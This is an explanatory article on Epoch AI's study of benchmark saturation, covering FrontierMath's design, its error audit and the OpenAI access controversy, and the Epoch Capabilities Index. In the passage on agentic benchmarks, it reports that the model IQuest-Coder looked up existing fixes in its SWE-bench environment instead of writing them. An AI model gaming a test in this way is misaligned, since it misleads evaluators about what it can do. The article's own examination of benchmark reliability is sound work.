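# Epoch AI on benchmark saturation and the pace of AI progress

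## What benchmark saturation is and how Epoch AI tracks it

Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that studies how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and what drives it. It tests AI models, collects results from tests that others run, and publishes both sets of results.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. One of the best known, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at roughly PhD level, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer distinguishes between them. GPQA Diamond is saturated. On 1 September 2026, the top three models on the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an evaluation firm, scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. Each question is worth about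 half a percentage point, so first and third place were about one and a half questions apart. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

A benchmark can distinguish between models only in the middle of its scoring range. Two models get different scores only if the test contains questions that one can answer and the other can't, and there are few such questions near either end of the range. A school arithmetic test, for example, can't rank two mathematicians, however much they differ in ability. The bottom of the range is not always zero, since guessing among four options gives 25% on GPQA Diamond. The top can also be below 100%. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%.

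Errors in benchmark answer keys are common enough to affect scores. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor quotes an estimate by the research lab FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, are likely wrong. A flawless model would then score around 70% on those questions. Epoch has corrected errors in FrontierMath, its own set of hard mathematics problems. LabIndex, a site that compiles facts about benchmarks, reports Epoch's estimate that about 8% of the questions in GPQA Diamond may be invalid. Scores above 95% are a little hard to reconcile with that estimate, unless it is too high or models sometimes give the keyed answer to an invalid question.

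A model might answer a benchmark's questions correctly by luck, or because it has seen the answers. Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's questions or answers during training, which can raise its score without raising its ability. This can happen without bad intent because developers train on text from the web, where benchmark questions circulate.

Models now reach the top of many new benchmarks within months, and even very good benchmarks tend to last only a year or two. Models could be improving faster than they used to. The tests could also have changed, since new ones may be easier or narrower than they look, or may start closer to what models can already do. Or scores could overstate ability because of contamination or training aimed at the kinds of questions on the test. These explanations can all be true at once, and a score of 95% is consistent with each, so much of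 what follows is an attempt to distinguish better models from easier tests and inflated scores.

### The Benchmarking Hub

Epoch AI (2024) launched its Benchmarking Hub, a public database of benchmark results, on 27 November 2024. Most published scores came from the companies that had built the models, and Epoch wanted to offer independent ones. The Hub opened with two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 (the hardest questions from a collection of high-school competition problems). According to the Hub's documentation, Epoch chose them because they were convenient to run, researchers used them a lot, and models had not yet saturated them.

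The last reason soon stopped applying to MATH Level 5. As scores on it approached the maximum, Epoch added Mock AIME, a harder set of problems in the style of an American mathematics competition. It also added FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs that users had reported in open-source software. The Hub's collection of tests therefore changes over time. Epoch picks tests because the best current models still fail parts of them, which partly explains why one test after another becomes saturated.

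Epoch produces some of the results itself and collects the rest from official leaderboards and other primary sources. When collecting results, it favours tests that resemble economically valuable work and would cost too much to run in-house. It knows less about how those scores were produced and relies on the benchmarks' creators to check them. In its own runs, Epoch uses the same documented settings across models and repeats each test, usually 16 times for GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME and 8 times for MATH Level 5. It reports the average score with a standard error, which estimates how much that average could vary by chance.

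Since the overhaul it announced in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), Epoch AI has also kept the prompt, response and score for every question. Anyone can read most of these logs online after solving a puzzle that keeps out automated crawlers. Without it, the test questions in the logs could end up in the training data of future models. For FrontierMath, Epoch shows logs for only ten public problems.

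Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrates the case for independent runs. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version it released in October 2024, but Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings. It could not tell which ones, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are).

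Gaps of that size seem to be unusual. Epoch AI later compared developers' reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own, using one model from each lab. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch measured 84.8%. Mistral had reported 48.6% for Mistral Large and Epoch measured 51.3%. Chance could account for either difference, and developers' scores do not appear inflated, at least on this test.

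Agreement between Epoch's run and the developer's can't rule out contamination, however, because a model that memorised answers in training will repeat them in both. Epoch warns that exposure to the exact questions, or to similar ones, could have inflated scores. It singles out MATH Level 5 because many developers have trained their models further on mathematical material that may overlap with the test.

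### The argument over whether saturation matters

Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast episode that the directory Moon FM dates to 1 May 2026, discusses the pessimistic view of benchmark saturation. The host, Anson Ho, presents the pessimists' case that most benchmarks last months and very good ones a year or two, and that building them can now cost millions of dollars. Models may also be able to pass a new test by the time a team has spent six months building it, he says.

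Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, replied that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He argued that even a test that models ace on release is worth having, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. He suggested that builders publish a few sample tasks early and drop the project if models solve them at once. He also gave the example of GPQA, for which paid experts wrote questions and tried out one another's in late 2023. By his estimate, it lasted about two years, even through the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and which immediately saturated several mathematics tests. On whether benchmarks are running out, Burnham said that if someone can spend half a day trying to get an AI system to do a useful task and it still fails, that task can be made into a benchmark.

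Tom Adamczewski, a senior research engineer at Epoch, agreed that benchmarks will survive but was less optimistic about what they show. In MirrorCode, the benchmark he developed, a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but whose code it can't see. Adamczewski meant it to be very hard, but models mastered many of the early tasks while he was still working on it. He accepts the rising cost of benchmarks because knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. But he is troubled by a "benchmark-reality gap". If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA's questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than the world had in fact seen when models scored 50%.

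Burnham answered that people had read too much into the test. A high GPQA score is good evidence that a model can answer self-contained, graduate-level science questions, but it could never show how much that helps a working scientist. He added that the investment and revenue now flowing into AI suggest the scores were a sign of something big, even if forecasters were wrong about its form and timing. Adamczewski conceded that he had been naive, but he suspects there is a deeper problem, which is that long, messy, real-world work may be hard to reduce to anything that can be scored. If so, better tests will keep disappointing in the same way.

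The two men disagree less about saturation than about how far a score generalises. Burnham's narrow reading is safer, but as he says himself, it holds only if nobody has trained the model on the test, which outsiders can seldom check. His claim that saturation does no harm also fits some benchmarks better than others. Saturation shows that models can do what a test measures if the test is sound, but it may show very little if the test is faulty or its questions have leaked.

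A few days after the podcast, Epoch AI declared classic reasoning benchmarks obsolete in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). It describes them as text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts can manage in several hours. Benchmark builders who want to leave models room to improve must now drop at least one of these features. They can add images, lengthen the tasks, accept answers that are hard to grade, or set problems that no human has solved. As an example of a task with images, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best model scored around 40%. By October, models had become much better at a related task, spotting mistakes in furniture assembly, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

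### How much a score depends on the test

Moritz Hardt, who wrote a new book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Epoch has looked at problems that come from how testers run a benchmark and from the quality of the benchmark itself.

How a simple benchmark is run has little effect on the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post in its opinion newsletter, raises prompts and temperature as two concerns among others, so Epoch varied both for one model on GPQA Diamond. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch found the differences statistically insignificant, since the benchmark has only 198 questions and repeated runs under identical settings vary about as much. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless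 reported the range as evidence of unreliability.

The effects are larger on agentic benchmarks, where a model works through many steps using tools. These tests need a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and keeps it running from step to step. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Scaffolds have improved along with models, so rising scores on these benchmarks can reflect both.

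For models with downloadable weights, the company that hosts the model can affect scores even more. The Decoder reproduced an Epoch chart in which one such model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Many of the low scores were due to cut-off and failed responses, which Epoch counted as wrong answers in this experiment. On the Hub, Epoch normally resolves such errors before it reports a score. These errors lower scores and make a benchmark look further from saturation than it is.

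Faults in a test environment can also raise scores. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger models on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder, a developer then noticed that the test environment contained each project's later history, and the model had looked up the fixes there instead of writing its own.

Benchmark questions can also be faulty. Stanford researchers searched nine popular benchmarks for flawed questions, and 84% of those they flagged had real flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*. That figure covers only the flagged questions, not all the questions in the benchmarks. Such flaws can make a weaker model score higher than a stronger one. In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project that Stewart describes as meant to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch rates each benchmark as verified,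 flawed, or not enough information. Of the 15 it had reviewed at launch, it verified 4, judged 9 flawed, and lacked the information to decide on 2. Fifteen is too few to estimate a rate for the whole field, but it is a poor result for tests that anyone might cite.

### Which benchmarks saturate

The broadest evidence on saturation comes from outside Epoch. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used text-based benchmarks to see which still separate the best models. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores on the leaderboard divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five models are tied, about 0.37 when the gap is one standard error, and close to 0 when it is two or more. They classified an index of 0.7 or above as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks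 reached that level.

That count depends heavily on how the study treats test size. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. This inflates the standard error and makes models look harder to separate. For a test of 198 questions on which the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 92%, using the square root gives an index of 0.71, which is high saturation, while using the full number gives an index below 0.01, in the lowest of their five bands. When they reran the analysis with full test sizes, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although most of the others moved just one band and the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. The study is therefore more reliable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are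 than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also measures only whether the top models' scores are close together. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation much as Epoch's writers do, as scores that are both close together and near the ceiling, and they call clustering at a lower level stagnation. But they use the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models all score about 30% would also get a high index, and some of the 29 benchmarks may have plenty of room left for improvement.

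Age and size were the properties most consistently associated with saturation. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though that trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. More questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than those with free-form answers.

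Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as contamination or wrong answers. Epoch judged a similar proportion flawed (9 in 15). The 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also almost two years older on average, so the study cannot show whether the flaws helped models score highly or whether people had just had longer to find flaws in the older benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with private test data and public ones. If leaked questions were the main cause of saturation, the private benchmarks should last longer. They advise builders not to rely on secrecy alone. Developers can train on material that resembles a hidden test without ever seeing it. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily miss a large effect.

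## FrontierMath: why Epoch AI built a harder test and how models came to solve it

By late 2024 the best AI models scored above 90% on two popular mathematics tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (the competition collection that supplied the Hub's Level 5 questions). Epoch AI wanted a test that left models much more room to improve. On 8 November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced *FrontierMath*, a collection of hundreds of new problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch tested six leading models, which could write and run Python code, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

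The original problems came in three tiers of difficulty. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, the QbitAI writer henry (2026) compares Tier 1 to a mathematics olympiad or a hard undergraduate course, and Tier 3 to the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. The Fields medalist Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems before the launch. He thought that, in the near term, solving them without a real expert would take something like a graduate student in a related field working with an AI and algebra software.

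### How the design guards against misleading scores

Epoch accepted only new, unpublished problems to guard against contamination. Every problem has a definite answer, such as a whole number or a matrix, that a short program can check, so that grading doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of a model's argument.

Answers that a program can check are sometimes easy to guess, as on multiple-choice tests. Epoch asked for problems whose answers were large numbers or complicated objects, so that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics. Reviewers checked the problems for shortcuts, mistakes and ambiguities. When Epoch had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 needed correction.

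One of the published sample problems builds on Artin's primitive root conjecture, which is about remainders. Dividing successive powers of 3 by 7 leaves remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which then repeat, so all six nonzero remainders appear. The powers of 2 leave only 2, 4 and 1. The conjecture concerns how often, among all prime numbers, the powers of a fixed number leave every nonzero remainder. The solver has to find a related proportion of the primes, which takes a good deal of number theory, but submits only a number.

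### OpenAI's funding and access

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, and OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a held-out set. Epoch is allowed to test any model on the problems and publish the results.

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as FrontierMath's funder. It asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of OpenAI's December announcement of o3, a reasoning model whose headline result was 25% on FrontierMath. When Epoch disclosed the funding, it did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about the arrangement.

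A post on the forum LessWrong, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, criticised this lack of transparency. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training a model on them. It could use them to check a model that grades steps of reasoning, and then use that grader to improve another model.

Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. Its contract had not barred it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such agreements. It also said it was finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

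That protection is partial, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them. Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added in July 2025, has a stronger safeguard. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of the tier's 48 private problems but has seen neither for the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

Results on the held-out problems can indicate whether OpenAI's access helped its models. On Tiers 1-3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference was statistically significant. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI lacked. These results show no sign that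 access inflated the Tier 4 scores, but a modest advantage remains possible on Tiers 1-3 because only 53 solutions were held out.

### Scores on version 1

Epoch corrected FrontierMath so heavily in June 2026 that earlier and later scores are not comparable. On version 1, developers' scores could also differ widely from Epoch's. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, while Epoch measured 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons, including that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and that it used 180 problems while Epoch used 290.

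Epoch's own runs are a more reliable guide to the trend, though its settings changed too. On Tiers 1-3, a June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10%, with 7% of the problems marked wrong because of connection errors. Models kept reaching the limit on how much text they could process per problem, so Epoch raised it tenfold that November. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 38%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March 2026.

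Tier 4 began with 50 problems, mostly by professors and postdocs, who each turned a several-week research project into one question. The best score at launch was about 5%, henry reports, and all models in all their runs had solved only three problems. Those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in late 2025. By January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March.

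In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. Epoch guessed that the models of the day would stay below 70% even with unlimited tries. The test itself was partly the cause of this apparent limit, though at the time the limit seemed to come from the models.

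### The errors and version 2

An early sign came in January 2026, when Epoch found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem. GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem, so Epoch had to raise their scores.

OpenAI then found more errors than expected while using the test, according to henry, and Epoch began an audit. It had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed one by one. Epoch said in an 11 May notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the AI review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were correct.

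Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). These 147 problems made up 42% of the original 350. Of the 338 that remain, 295 are in Tiers 1-3 and 43 in Tier 4.

The second reviews in 2024 had suggested an error rate of 5%, and Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* cites an earlier estimate of 7% to 10%. The audit found a rate several times as high. Human reviewers probably missed errors because checking an answer properly can mean spending days solving the problem. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, which made them much better at flagging answers that looked wrong.

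Because of these errors, models had not received credit for some correct answers, which hid progress. Stewart reported that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1-3 and 88% on Tier 4. Anthropic had no access to the private problems, so OpenAI's arrangement can't explain that result.

By a rough calculation, repairs to the faulty problems could account for about two thirds of the apparent jump from 50% in March to 87% in June. If a third of the problems in version 1 had rejected correct answers, no model could have scored much above 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would mean it was solving about three quarters of the sound problems. A better model would then account for only the rise from about 75% to 87%. The repairs' real share could be smaller, since some faulty problems may have been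 only ambiguous and models may have guessed the intended meaning.

The audit could also have biased the test slightly in the models' favor, because AI reviewers are more likely to flag an answer that differs from their own than a wrong answer that matches it. Human review protects against bad corrections, but it can't catch errors in problems that nobody flagged.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the new model scored 98% on Tier 4, and called the test saturated. The more exact figure is 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. henry reports that Astra also solved the one problem that had defeated every earlier model. Epoch agreed that Tier 4 was saturated after 14 months.

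### Whether short answers reward shortcuts

Even a flawless test of this kind might measure the wrong skill. A former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad argued this in early 2025 in a forum post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. In OpenAI's tests, o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath, but when he tried the model on school competition problems that require proofs, it did worse than he had in ninth grade. He suspected the format was responsible. In contests with numerical answers, he argued, the main idea is often familiar and the difficulty lies in the calculation. He had helped choose problems for such contests and found it surprisingly hard to write creative ones.

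The comparison was not quite fair, because he had used the ordinary chat interface. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, replied that OpenAI had given the model drastically longer to reason. But Glazer himself had expected o3 to win an olympiad gold easily, based on its FrontierMath score. One contributor to the test added that the problems varied greatly in how easily their answers could be guessed. He had treated resistance to guessing as a central constraint, while another contributor, Daniel Litt, had written that he hadn't fully absorbed that requirement.

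The contributor who replied had also written the Artin sample problem. The post's author pointed out that a formula in that problem made no sense, an error that apparently nobody had reported in the four months since publication. The author asked who could say what a score of 60% meant if so few mathematicians had read the samples closely.

Models did find some shortcuts later. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about and that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts. Astra's solution, however, was close to his own.

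The objection is weaker now than it was in 2025, because models have also become good at proofs. First Proof (2026), a separate project, gave AI systems ten research problems with known but unpublished solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty expert reviewers graded the written proofs in October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, a system built on it, solved nine. The reviewers were less happy with the writing, and judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Ten problems is a small sample, but a model that could only find numerical answers would not have done so well.

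### Testing models on unsolved problems

First Proof's problems, like FrontierMath's, already had solutions. Research also involves answering questions that nobody has answered, and Epoch began testing this in January 2026 with a pilot of 14 unsolved problems, described in its *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve each problem, so there were no existing answers that could leak.

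Epoch wrote a program for each problem that checks proposed solutions, instead of using an answer key. One problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23. No known method could find one, but a computer can quickly test a candidate. This approach excludes the many questions that call for a general proof. Some problems may also have no solution that the program could accept. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that the share of such problems is very likely at least 10% and probably below 40%.

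GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first solution in March 2026, when two outside users gave it a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Brian and Larson had tried several times to prove it themselves. Epoch AI then got solutions from Google's and Anthropic's models, according to its *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch later dropped the problem from the set because it judged the problem not notable enough.

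Two better-known problems were solved in August. One asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Three people working with Claude solved it, and Epoch provisionally credited the solution to AI. A team also solved the M23 problem with help from AI. Epoch at first counted that as a human result, because one member said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work alone, according to the changelog on its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* page.

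Epoch has had to repair this set as well. By September it had removed two problems because their checking programs were unreliable, and a third because it doubted that a small enough solution existed. Epoch also retires problems once someone solves them, so the set gives no percentage score for comparing models.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch launched on 1 September 2026, does give a success rate. Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of open questions, and AI companies have often announced solutions to them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Tao's complaint: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody can work out a success rate without knowing the failures, so Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 of the most interesting and difficult in advance. He chose only problems whose solution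 would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it.

A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which software can check every step. The test can therefore include problems that need a general proof, and a model can solve a false conjecture by disproving it. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Epoch ran five models at launch. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

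Astra did better with larger budgets and repeated attempts, solving five problems in all. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that this took over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the scored run. One of the extra solutions settled a question from 1931 that Erdős had called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

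The 3% may understate what Astra can do, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, on distances between points in the plane, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Much of the extra length came from an established result that Lean's library lacked. On the other hand, the test supplies the questions, and in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder than answering it.

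By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came on 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI attributes the new results to an unreleased internal model. The 17 include solutions by anyone at any cost, so the total isn't comparable to Astra's 3%. A quarter of the problems had published solutions within two months of launch, and future models may be trained on those solutions. Epoch therefore plans to compare such models only on the problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

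## How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks into one scale

When a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, the old and new scores can't be compared directly. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, in 2023, and GPT-5 scored about 25% on FrontierMath in 2025. Those two percentages don't show whether GPT-5 is better, or by how much. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch's attempt to make such results comparable. It estimates a single number for each model's general capability from its scores on whichever benchmarks it was tested on.

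The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. The index ranks Google's models against their competitors, but Epoch has full rights over the index, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### From scores to a common scale

Ho and colleagues assume that three numbers determine the score of a model m on a benchmark b:

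score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, x is zero and the expected score is 50%. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how steeply scores rise around that point. If the questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can answer one of them needs only slightly more capability to answer most. A mix of easy and hard questions gives a shallower slope.

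In an example with invented numbers, two tests both have a slope of 0.15, but test A has a difficulty of 120 and test B has a difficulty of 150. For a model with a capability of 135, the formula gives a score of σ(0.15 × 15), or about 90%, on test A.

| Model's capability | Expected score on test A | Expected score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 90% | 10% |
| 150 | 99% | 50% |
| 165 | 99.9% | 90% |

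The models at 150 and 165 are 40 percentage points apart on test B but less than one point apart on test A, which is saturated for both.

In practice, Epoch knows only the scores and has to estimate everything else from them. It can do this because some models have taken several tests. If a model scores 90% on test A and 10% on test B, and both slopes are 0.15, test B must be roughly 30 points harder. Epoch can then place an old model that took only test A and a new one that took only test B on the same scale.

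A link between two models can run through several tests. In Epoch's data, Falcon-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 7% on GSM8K, and GPT-4 scored 92%. On the competition problems of Mock AIME, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 87%. GPT-4 therefore links Falcon-7B to GPT-5, although it would be a poor link on its own because its scores are close to 100% and 0%. The estimates depend on many such overlaps, including some on tests of intermediate difficulty.

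Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with fewer than four scores. They then estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a least-squares fit, which minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, and added a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a model doesn't get a higher capability estimate just for being newer or larger.

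The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Choosing a different benchmark made little difference to the results.

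On the paper's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that they score 130 and 150, which makes one of the paper's units about 24 ECI points. The values 130 and 150 are arbitrary, and there is no maximum score. WinoGrande's difficulty is about 87 on the ECI scale.

The index has grown since the paper. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Models released before 2023 are excluded because earlier data are sparse. If Epoch has several results for a model on one benchmark, such as runs with different amounts of reasoning, it uses the best result.

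Epoch also adjusts scores before fitting them, so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest score possible given errors in the answer key counts as 100%. For example, Epoch puts the error rate of FrontierMath's first version at 43% on Tiers 1-3, so a score of 50% counts as about 88%. This may raise scores too much, since models can still get credit on some of the faulty problems. If a model has been tested on both versions of FrontierMath, Epoch uses only its score on the corrected one.

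### How quickly a benchmark saturates

The formula also gives the time a benchmark takes to saturate at a steady rate of progress. A score of 10% corresponds to x = −ln 9 and a score of 90% to x = ln 9. To get from one to the other, the best models must gain 2 ln 9 (about 4.4) divided by the slope. If they gain g points a year, the time in years is:

2 ln 9 / (slope × g)

Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. Scores on a benchmark with a slope of 0.15 would take 4.9 years to go from 10% to 90% at the slower rate and 2.1 years at the faster one. With a slope of 0.3, they would take 2.4 years at the slower rate.

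Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Because its slope is steeper, ARC-AGI would saturate in 3.5 years by the formula if capabilities improved by 6 points a year, while WeirdML would take 3.9 years even if they improved by 14 points a year.

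A test also saturates sooner if models start with a higher score. With a slope of 0.15 and growth of 14 points a year, models take 1.2 years to go from 40% to 90%, compared with 2.1 years from 10%.

Several benchmarks saturating in quick succession therefore can't show on their own that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues warn that such a run may be misleading, because ordinary scores don't show a benchmark's slope or its difficulty relative to other benchmarks. On FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, the best score rose from about 5% to 98% in 14 months. If models gained 14 index points a year, that rise would require a slope of about 0.4, nearly twice ARC-AGI's, unless they were improving faster at mathematics than in general. Correcting faulty problems also contributed to the rise.

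### How well the formula fits

Ho and colleagues compared the formula's predicted scores with the actual ones using R², which is 1 when predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, but the researchers tested it on the same scores they had used to fit it. Some of the agreement is automatic because the fit had 253 adjustable numbers for 1,324 scores.

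A better test is whether the estimated capabilities predict results that weren't used to estimate them. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond scores alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A few benchmarks did better than the combined estimate, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR.

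Their line implies that time horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a figure of roughly 5 points as of the index's launch. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index as a benchmark, so agreement between the index and time horizons is no longer independent evidence.

The estimates are least reliable for benchmarks that are very new or nearly saturated. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores don't show whether it is hard or extremely hard, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Later models' scores should correct this, but early estimates could make a new benchmark seem further beyond current models than it is.

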